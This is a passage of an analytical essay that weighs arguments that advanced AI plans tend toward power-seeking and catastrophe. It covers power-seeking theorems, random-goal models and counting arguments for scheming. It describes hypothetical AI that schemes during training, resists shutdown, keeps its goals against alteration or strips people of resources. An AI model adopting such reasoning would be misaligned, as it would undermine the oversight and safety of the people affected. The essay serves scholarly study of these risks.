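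A harder goal can cause more damage when the plan for reaching it uses more land or materials, or introduces technology whose effects nobody understands. Not every hard goal requires such a plan. A mathematical proof, for example, can be extremely hard to find yet need little more than a computer and some electricity.

The damage also depends on how competent the agent is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that random behaviour is usually safe. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there. A coding agent that acts at random on the software for an energy grid might cause minor problems, but it would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted. In their model, catastrophe comes from a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. Preventing catastrophe without limiting the agent's capabilities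 would require an impractical amount of information about what people want.

Even if random changes to the world are bad, most random *actions* hardly change anything, so plan space as a whole is probably full of harmless plans that achieve nothing. A hard goal excludes those plans. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign. They prove that under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in an objective without deception.

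### How much harm side effects can explain

For ambitious goals, side effects are enough to support the weakest version of the claim, that most successful plans have some bad effect. Even if a plan has only a small chance of damaging any given feature, there are so many features that most plans will damage at least one, unless the damage is concentrated in a few plans.

The case for serious harm is fairly strong when a plan changes a large part of the world, the goal demands an extreme result, and the things the goal leaves out compete with it for the same resources. The case is weak for plans that stay small or stop once they have done enough, and whole-brain emulation might allow such plans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem can't settle whether the harm would be serious, because it assumes a robot that can already change the entire world as far as its limits allow.

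Extinction is much harder to cause this way, because nothing directs a side effect at the people who survive it. The exceptions are side effects that remove something everyone depends on. For example, a plan that used up most of the oxygen in the atmosphere would kill everyone, even if nobody intended it. But the three mechanisms give no reason to think that most successful plans would need to do anything on that scale.

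Turner made a similar distinction in an earlier essay, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. He conjectured that goals which don't match what people want tend to lead to catastrophe *because* they give an agent reasons to seek power. He allowed for two exceptions. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is useless but harmless, and an agent that values hurting people already has a reason to hurt them. A commenter on *Human values are complicated and fragile* suggested a clearer wording, that when the best policy for a goal that isn't evil in itself is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. This remains a conjecture, but if it is right, the case for extinction needs an argument that successful plans seek power.

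## Do most goals favour gaining power?

If the case for extinction needs plans that involve seeking power, its obvious support is a small set of mathematical results called power-seeking theorems. They make instrumental convergence provable, at least in simple models.

### Resources in a region the agent ignores

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Actions can use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values, and follows the strategy with the highest total. People live in one region, and the agent assigns the same value to all of that region's possible final states.

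Let $u$ be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions if it takes nothing from the people's region. Suppose it could gather resources from the people's region without using up more than it gains, and that those resources would let it reach a total above $u$. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from the people's region.

The paper's toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside the people's region. Suppose the people's region is 1010 and the rest of the universe is 0000. If the agent leaves the people's bits alone, it has to burn two of the other bits to flip the remaining two, so it gets two 1s ($u = 2$). If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can flip all four of the others ($u = 4$).

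An agent that cared only a little about the people's region would still burn its bits. If leaving them untouched were worth 1 to the agent, it would score 3 by leaving them and 4 by burning them. It would leave them alone only if doing so were worth more than 2. An agent with its own preferences about the region might rearrange the bits instead, which would be no better for the people who lived there. By the same reasoning, Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that a powerful agent would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trading than from taking what they had.

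This result describes what an agent does if it is nearly indifferent to the place where people live and strong enough to strip it of resources. It doesn't establish how many goals would make an agent that indifferent. The paper also acknowledges that a literal maximiser would have to be more or less omniscient, so the model can't be used to predict which strategies a limited system would find.

### What "most" means in Turner's theorems

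In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and four colleagues counted goals using a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

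They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state $s$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. A state that leads to any of three others, where the agent can then stay for good, has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

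There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most of them" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues compared each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to the states in a different order. They say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second, so "most" can mean exactly half.

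They proved that this holds whenever, after a relabelling of states, the first action leads to all the futures that the second leads to, and possibly more. The states that each action leads to must also be out of reach if the agent does anything else. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left or shut down. Both rooms contain several states, but the right-hand room has one more in which the agent can stay. Most reward functions favour right over left, and either room over shutdown, because an agent that has shut down can only stay that way.

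The theorem concerns keeping options open. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but didn't prove, that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture is the part most relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

### One end state against k

In the simplest case, an agent has two actions. The first leads to a single end state, and the second lets the agent choose among $k$ other end states. The agent stays in its end state forever, and only that state's reward matters. The $k+1$ rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability.

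The second action is optimal unless the single end state has the highest reward of all. Since nothing distinguishes the states before the draw, each is equally likely to come out on top, and

$$P(\text{second action is optimal}) = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This is 50% when $k$ is 1, 90% when it is 9 and 99% when it is 99. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

Counting permutations gives the same answer. There are $(k+1)!$ ways to assign $k+1$ different rewards to the states, and $k!$ of them put the highest reward on the single state. The fraction that favours the first action is therefore $k!/(k+1)!$, or $1/(k+1)$.

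### Agents that are not optimal

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. To address this, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) considers any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable parameters, such as a utility function or the settings of a training run. Roughly, a procedure is *retargetable* if permuting the parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every parameter setting that leads to the smaller set has several permuted versions that lead to the larger set, then most settings lead to the larger set.

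Suppose one end state is on the left and three are on the right, and a clumsy agent reaches its favourite only 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. It goes right 90% of the time if its favourite is on the right, and 30% of the time if its favourite is on the left. Three of the four possible favourites are on the right, so the agent is likely to go right under most of its possible goals. A similar argument covers agents that settle for any outcome above some threshold.

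The result doesn't apply to a procedure that shuts down whatever its parameters are, because nobody can retarget it. But developers also need retargetability to aim a system at a harmless outcome. Someone who knows how to choose a setting can get it easily, even if only one random permutation in a thousand would produce it.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that these results are far from enough to support a case for catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often confuse. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them to an extent that, if successful,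 would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would rob anyone for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. So the claim that someone would rob for money needs more support than the claim that they want it, and the claim that they would try to rule the world needs more still.

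He thinks Turner and colleagues mostly support a different claim, that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That would matter if such agents existed, but it is no reason to expect them. The technical notion of power that Turner and colleagues use is no reason either, because an agent that wants to save the whales would also like to be in a good position to achieve its goals.

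The best reply is that the theorems were only one premise of a wider argument. As Tarsney sets it out, agents tend by default to seek power, and developers can't be confident before releasing a system that training has removed this tendency. He adds that even a 50/50 chance of such a tendency in the first superintelligent agent would be ample reason to worry. On this view, Thorstad's bank example counts against him, since he refrains only because he has other values, and whether an AI will have them is the point in dispute. Thorstad answers that language models already show a good grasp of morality. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. That is some evidence against the crudest stories about misread instructions, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would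 do during a long task.

Thorstad's second challenge is that the result depends on how we count outcomes. His example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 end states and the rest of the world has nine, the reasoning behind $k/(k+1)$ makes Dreamland the best choice for about 99% of goals. That would imply that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we instead say that any sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's end states as one outcome, Dreamland is best for only 10% of goals, but then we are judging which differences matter rather than just counting states.

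A defender can accept this. The result about shutdown could still hold under a sensible way of dividing up outcomes, since being switched off does seem to be one kind of outcome and staying on leads to many kinds. But the percentages would then come from how the outcomes are divided, not from the theorem.

Finally, Thorstad questions whether we can learn anything about an agent by permuting its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the permutations of those values make a crime the best option. His upbringing and capacity to learn made those permutations very unlikely, so it isn't luck that he prefers to help her. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

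This objection seems right, within limits. We can predict behaviour from a count of permutations only if the process that produced the agent could easily have produced the permuted versions. Tarsney concedes this, saying he has given no reason to think real AI systems will have anything like randomly generated goals.

### Sampling desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if we grant that an AI's desires are random, we get little support for the usual list of convergent goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws at random how much Sia wants each way the world could turn out. The draws are independent and have the same average, and values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it.

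In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more options a bias appears, towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome takes the full value of that outcome, whether high or low. An act with four equally likely outcomes takes the average of four random values, which is usually unremarkable. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

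$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$. This is 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the one with four outcomes. Acts with a wider spread come first more often, and last more often too. The effect can be modest. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow's figures are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology leaves less to chance than other things an agent could do. An agent that makes itself smarter may find it harder to foresee what it will do next.

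When Sia makes a series of choices, she is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which she can take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, her favourite is one of the last nine with probability 9/10 (the $k/(k+1)$ case again), so she will probably wait. But this bias can also lead her to risk her life. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same decision again if she is still alive. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if she picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it, she is, other things equal, much more likely to play than to stop.

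The last bias he describes is towards keeping the desires she already has. He stresses that all three biases make some choices *more likely* than others without making them likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper objected that the equal odds compare single plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent might be equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all agents' best plans might still start with improving technology. Similarly, in Gallow's own game, Sia is equally likely to prefer any prize to any other, yet nine of the ten plans for getting a prize begin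 with waiting.

Gallow replied that more plans begin with the power-seeking step, which biases Sia towards it, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, which biases her against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. Other commenters doubted his assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent, since anyone who likes one world will probably like very similar ones.

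The objection shows that even if each pair of plans is 50/50, some first step may still be favoured. It doesn't show that gaining power is the favoured first step in the real world, because the size of the effect depends on what the agent can do and what it must give up for each option. Gallow also points out that in many formal models, an agent can care about where it ends up but not about how it gets there. An agent that values the activity of calculating digits of pi might not want to interrupt it to destroy humanity.

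### When positions can be ranked by power

Tarsney's paper partly responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He drops the assumption that the agent receives a reward at each step and works with decision trees, in which an agent makes choices and meets chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each position in the tree offers a set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes), and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of them. His random agent maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others. All permutations of its utilities across outcomes are equally likely, and no utility function is ruled out.

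Whether such an agent prefers the more powerful of two positions depends on what "a wider range" means.

| Why the first position gives more power | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the second does, and others | More than half |
| It extends the second position's lotteries in every direction | Certain |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the second position's lotteries, and others | At least half |
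| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | More than half |

These results are less trivial than they look, because they imply that a random agent will accept at least some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in the second row's sense. But Tarsney acknowledges that the first two rows will rarely apply, since nearly every real choice closes off some options.

He also proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every pair and predict which one a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and is fully satisfied by the rest gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position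 and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't value the others gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Whether a random agent will choose the power to prevent an outcome or the power to cause one therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

This difficulty disappears when absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about agents with a real chance of taking over, but much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get everything they want and trying is risky.

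Even then, the agent has to compare its chance of success with what it already has. If absolute power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0, an agent that can expect 0.9 without trying to take over will try only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed, while one that can expect 0.1 needs only a 10% chance. Power for one agent also doesn't have to mean less for others. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone suggested, so they all have absolute power over the toppings.

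### What it takes to promote a goal

Bostrom's version of the informal argument relies on the idea that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would *promote* almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin, another philosopher, asks what "promote" means here. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what the action should be compared with.

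On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline does. The baseline can't be doing nothing, because doing nothing sometimes promotes a goal, as when a job applicant will be hired only by staying quiet, and it can't make success more likely than itself. Not performing the action fails as a baseline too. Suppose writing to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee the job, and the applicant would write to one if not the other. On this test, writing to the head of department doesn't promote getting the job. Sharadin prefers to say that an action promotes a goal only relative to a specific alternative, so "Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal" is incomplete until the alternative is specified. He concludes that neither this account of promotion nor the main rival, based on how well an action fits a goal, supports the alarming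 conclusion.

His point counts against loose statements of the thesis. It mostly doesn't apply to the theorems, because they already compare one action with another, as when an agent enters the right-hand room rather than shutting down. But they don't compare seizing vast resources with the ordinary ways of getting something done, such as renting a laboratory.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute only one item on the list, goal preservation. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but doesn't require it to keep those goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals.

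The strongest reply is that an agent deciding whether to let someone alter its goals will judge the alteration by the goals it still has. In Gallow's example, Sia can choose between two prizes with her present desires or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. She might also care about the change itself, so there are three outcomes to compare: keeping her desires and taking either prize, or changing them and taking the first. Keeping her desires is better if either of the first two outcomes beats the third. If all three values come from the same distribution, the chance of that is 2/3. This is a tendency in a simple case, not a requirement of rationality, so Southan, Ward and Semler could accept it. But a tendency may be enough for predicting what AI systems will do.

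### What the theorems say about trained systems

Turner now thinks that we can learn little from his theorems about the systems people build, and he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. One reason is that an optimal policy in the theorems maximises reward by definition, whereas in modern reinforcement learning, reward roughly determines how strongly each training example changes the network. A network trained this way may come to pursue something correlated with reward, or may not pursue any single goal, so a result about most reward functions doesn't necessarily apply to the goals of most trained networks.

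The other reason, which underlies Thorstad's example of the old lady, is that training doesn't draw a goal at random from a set of permutations. What a network learns depends on its data, architecture and training method, and a count of reward functions includes none of these. The 2022 extension to imperfect agents doesn't remove this difficulty, because a result about "most parameter settings" still has to be shown to apply to the settings that developers use.

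### Goals are not plans

Even if all these objections failed, the theorems would not by themselves establish success-conditioned convergence, which is a claim about the different plans that achieve one fixed goal. The theorems instead vary the goal while keeping the kind of planner fixed.

Gallow's example of ten prizes shows that the share of goals that favour keeping options open can differ widely from the share of successful plans for a given goal that do so. Nine of the ten goals (90%) favour waiting on the first day, which keeps options open. If the goal is to get the first prize, only one plan succeeds, and it involves no waiting, so the share of successful plans that keep options open is zero. For the tenth prize, the share is 100%.

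Knowing that most other goals favour gaining power doesn't tell us what proportion of the plans for whole-brain emulation would involve gaining it. Power might make plans for whole-brain emulation more likely to succeed, but that is a separate claim about one hard task. Any claim about what "most" of these plans do also depends on how much weight each plan is given.

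## What does "most plans" mean when plans can be weighted in many ways?

There are infinitely many possible plans, since adding a step to any plan makes a new one. A proportion of an infinite set has no fixed value until someone specifies how to count. Suppose infinitely many safe plans and infinitely many dangerous ones would achieve a goal. If someone lists them alternately, half of the plans in any long stretch of the list are dangerous. If they put nine dangerous plans after each safe one, 90% are dangerous. Both lists contain the same plans, because neither kind ever runs out.

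There are infinitely many possible plans, so they can't all be equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or more than 100%. A *weighting* is a rule that gives each plan a share of the total probability. "Most successful plans are dangerous" then means that more than half of the probability given to successful plans goes to dangerous ones.

Finite lists have the problem that Thorstad raised with Dreamland, because their length depends on how finely someone describes the plans. "Rent a laboratory" could be one entry or 365, one for each starting date. Suppose a goal has two workable strategies, renting a laboratory and seizing other people's computers, and someone writes down 10 versions of the first and 990 of the second. Dangerous plans then get half of the probability if each strategy has equal weight, but 99% if each version does.

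### Three ways to draw a chord

Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about probability, shows the same difficulty in geometry. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with all three corners on the circle. A chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The puzzle is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

| Way of drawing the chord | When it is longer than the side | Probability |
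|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | The point is inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

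Each method spreads the probability evenly over endpoints, distances or midpoints, and none of them is a mistake. The question has no single answer because "a random chord" doesn't specify how to choose the chord.

A 2026 forum post applied the paradox to the argument that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so an AI will probably end up with one that isn't. The author compared this to judging land area from a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Reducing a complicated mind to its "goal" is also a kind of projection and may make some possibilities look much larger than they are. The author thought people should look first at the process that produces the AI, but didn't reject all counting arguments.

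A defender of counting could point out that none of the three methods makes the longer chord more likely than not. People who disagree about the weighting can therefore still agree about "most", provided that every reasonable weighting gives the same answer.

### Weighting by length

Length weighting, the rule in Bensinger's thought experiment, usually halves a plan's weight for each extra bit. Suppose that one safe plan takes 20 bits to write and 1,000 dangerous plans take 35 bits each, and that all of them would succeed. If every plan counts equally, 1,000 out of 1,001 are dangerous, or 99.9%. With length weighting, the safe plan's share is

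$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-20} + 1000 \times 2^{-35}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1000/32{,}768} \approx 0.97$$

so a random draw returns the safe plan about 97% of the time.

Counting strings of bits equally, instead of plans, also gives this result, because more strings begin with a short plan than with a long one. Suppose a machine reads a random string of 40 bits, carries out the plan at the beginning and ignores the rest. Each plan has to show where it ends. The safe plan leaves 20 bits free, so $2^{20}$ strings, about a million, begin with it. Each of the 1,000 dangerous plans leaves five bits free, so 32 strings begin with it, or 32,000 for all of them. About 97% of the strings that produce a successful plan therefore produce the safe one.

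Length weighting doesn't always favour safety. If the safe plan needed 20 more bits to specify what to leave alone, it would be 40 bits long and have about 0.003% of the weight. Whether dangerous plans get most of the weight depends on how many there are at each length and how much longer the safe ones are. Nobody has measured either quantity for a goal like whole-brain emulation.

The lengths also depend on the language used to describe the plans. Suppose a second language has a short word for a technique that all 1,000 dangerous plans use, so that each of them now takes only 20 bits to describe, the same as the safe plan. The safe plan's share then falls from 97% to 0.1%, although the plans are the same.

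A standard theorem limits this effect. If each of two general-purpose programming languages can express a translator for the other, a plan's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the plan is. But if that number is 100, the weights can still differ by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Bensinger's claim was about any existing formal language, so it requires dangerous plans to outweigh safe ones by enough that the choice of language doesn't matter.

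One can also choose a language that gives almost any answer. If a system proposes plan $\pi$ with probability $P(\pi)$, there is a code that describes the plan in about $-\log_2 P(\pi)$ bits, so likely plans have short descriptions. Weighting plans by their length in that code reproduces the system's probabilities. Length weighting is therefore informative only if someone has chosen the language for other reasons.

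### The case against counting

The fullest attack on counting arguments concerns goals rather than plans. *The counting argument for scheming*, part of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, considers whether training might produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. Counted by their goals, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

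Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A neural network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that handles new examples correctly has to compute something fairly specific, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training examples. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by this argument training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

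Their numerical example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about $10^{430,100,828}$ ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on 992 problems. Getting all of those right still leaves about $10^{430,096,561}$ ways to answer the others. If each way were equally likely, the chance of answering even half of the remaining problems correctly would be roughly one in $10^{185,000,000}$. Yet the network learned to solve problems outside its training set. Larger networks can represent more of the bad functions, but they usually do better on new examples.

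Ordinary training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks got nearly all their training examples right and did no better than chance on the rest. Many of them had settings close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, the ordinarily trained network reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while the bad networks around it stayed below 53%.

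Belrose and Pope blamed the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give all possible outcomes equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Even for dice, it fails when applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner. It also gives any event a probability of 50% if the only outcomes we list are that it happens and that it doesn't.

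They also rejected the appeal to simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description, simple outcomes are more likely only in a language that gives likely outcomes short descriptions, and choosing such a language requires already knowing which outcomes are likely. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Turner endorsed their case in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he wrote that the counting argument provides "~0 evidence".

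The failure of the counting argument is not enough to justify the 0.1% figure. If counting is uninformative, it gives no reason either to expect scheming or to rule it out. Belrose and Pope also relied partly on separate claims about what networks learn easily, which they had sketched only briefly. A commenter who also thought the counting argument weak objected that training might reward deception directly, so schemers could be common regardless of how many possible goals they have.

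### From goals to plans

The criticism of the principle of indifference applies equally to plans. Even if most successful plans are dangerous, it doesn't follow that a system will probably choose a dangerous one, unless its choices roughly match the weighting used to define "most".

Sorting programs are a close parallel to the overfitting example. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, on a computer that holds $2^{20}$ files, about a million. For any program that works, about a million others sort the list and then delete one file. If every program counts equally, nearly all successful programs are destructive, but a competent programmer hardly ever writes a destructive one.

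Length weighting does much better here. Suppose the delete command takes 10 bits and a file name takes 20. Each destructive program then has $2^{-30}$ of the clean program's weight, and there are $2^{20}$ of them, so together they have $2^{-10}$ of its weight, or about 0.1%. The number of files cancels out because each doubling adds one bit to every name. Splitting a plan into variants therefore no longer changes the result, provided naming one of $n$ variants takes $\log_2 n$ bits.

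Belrose and Pope doubted that an AI has a definite goal inside it, and argued that talk of goals is mostly a way of summarising behaviour. This objection doesn't apply to plans, because a plan is a definite sequence of actions. But their essay also discusses a rule from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to whatever does the explaining. If one thing causes another, we should spread our probability evenly over the possible causes and work out the probability of the effect from there. A system's plan is an effect of its design, training and instructions, so by this rule we shouldn't spread probability evenly over plans.

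Belrose and Pope gave the example of a hospital whose software asks a language model for $N$ possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. The choice depends on which plans the model tends to propose as well as on the scores. They argued that raising $N$ would lead to plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to hacking or blackmail. The example supports their point about scheming, but it isn't wholly reassuring, because a patient who needs the operation could die without it.

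### What a count of restaurants tells us

Carlsmith replied that he relied mainly on a looser, "hazy" version of the argument. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until we have some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope had objected that the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting. Carlsmith agreed, but thought giving overfitting that weight would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence.

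Carlsmith gave the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob also went out for another leisure activity and chose golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about the golf, but Carlsmith saw little reason to change the guess about dinner.

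The guess about dinner seems right, but counting may work unusually well for restaurants. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many of its people eat in them, so the count is evidence about what diners choose. Nothing comparable connects the number of dangerous plans someone could write down with the plans a system will choose.

Carlsmith also gave the example of a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Before seeing any evidence, nobody would give a particular resident a 50% chance of guilt, and something near one in 1,000 seems sensible even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. Belrose and Pope need to explain why indifference works there. One possible answer is that people come in natural units, so listing a resident 365 times wouldn't make him a likelier suspect, whereas listing a plan 365 times can give it more weight.

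Carlsmith thought that if Belrose and Pope had direct evidence that training disfavours schemers, they should argue for that, because it would matter much more than the philosophy of counting. Applied to plans, this makes the hazy argument a reason to check whether a system proposes dangerous plans, but the argument doesn't support Bensinger's "very high probability", which requires a particular weighting.

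### Does almost any weighting give the same verdict?

A commenter on the 2026 forum post offered a way to avoid choosing a weighting. The commenter argued that some of the possible ways to set the connections in a neural network with a quadrillion layers would produce a superintelligence, but that hardly any of those superintelligences would be friendly. Friendly ones would be common only if the weighting included a lot of specific information about human values, so they would be rare under almost any weighting without it. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* made a similar claim about every reasonable weighting he could define.

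The post's author answered that saying almost all weightings agree is itself a counting argument, which needs a weighting of the weightings, so the original problem returns. As a counterexample, the author argued that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce something with legs, yet evolution produces legs readily because they are useful. Counting sequences would therefore wrongly suggest that intelligent animals almost never have legs. The author added that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a selection process that favours leaving people alive as reliably as evolution favours legs.

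*Counting Arguments and AI* draws a similar lesson from biology. Creationists' calculations that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance don't apply to evolution, because it doesn't assemble proteins from scratch. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% alike, so making one from the other is fairly easy. Gyges argues that AI developers also search near what they already have, using data that people produced. This answers the claim that good outcomes are unreachable because they are rare, but it doesn't settle whether the search will keep finding them for much harder tasks.

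The share of plans that are safe under an initial weighting can matter less than whether checks can detect the dangerous ones. Suppose that, under some ignorant weighting, only one successful plan in a billion is safe. Suppose also that every safe plan passes a series of checks, while each dangerous plan has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. Each check then doubles the odds in favour of safety, so the odds are about even after 30 checks and about 1,100 to 1 in favour after 40. But if one dangerous plan in a million looks harmless enough to pass every check, about 1,000 undetectable dangerous plans remain for each safe one, and no number of further checks can raise the safe share above about 0.1%.

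The commenter who proposed the network accepted something like this, and said that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting odds. But he argued that we still need some starting odds. Suppose someone offered the post's author a bet that would win him a billion dollars if humanity survives superintelligence and lose him one cent if it doesn't. The commenter said that refusing would be absurd, and that accepting implies a probability. The author conceded that willingness to bet implies some probabilities, but was reluctant to bet at close to even odds. The concession seems right. Bertrand's paradox shows that ignorance doesn't single out one weighting, but people making decisions still need to use one or consider several.

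### When counting predicts well

Sometimes a counting argument fails because it counts the wrong things, and counting the right ones fixes it. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied to the overfitting example by pointing out that training adjusts a network's settings rather than choosing directly among functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do, so if one counts settings, networks should generalise, as they do. Another commenter then asked what the counting contributed once some possibilities were weighted so much more heavily than others. Any given lottery ticket will probably lose, because most tickets lose and each has the same chance. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong.

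Counting works in the gas analogy that a commenter raised against Turner. If each of 10,000 particles is equally likely to be on either side, the probability that shutting the door traps more than 55% of them on the left is about one in $10^{23}$. The prediction also holds if the weighting is moderately wrong. If each particle has a 51% chance of being on the left, 55% is still eight standard deviations above the mean.

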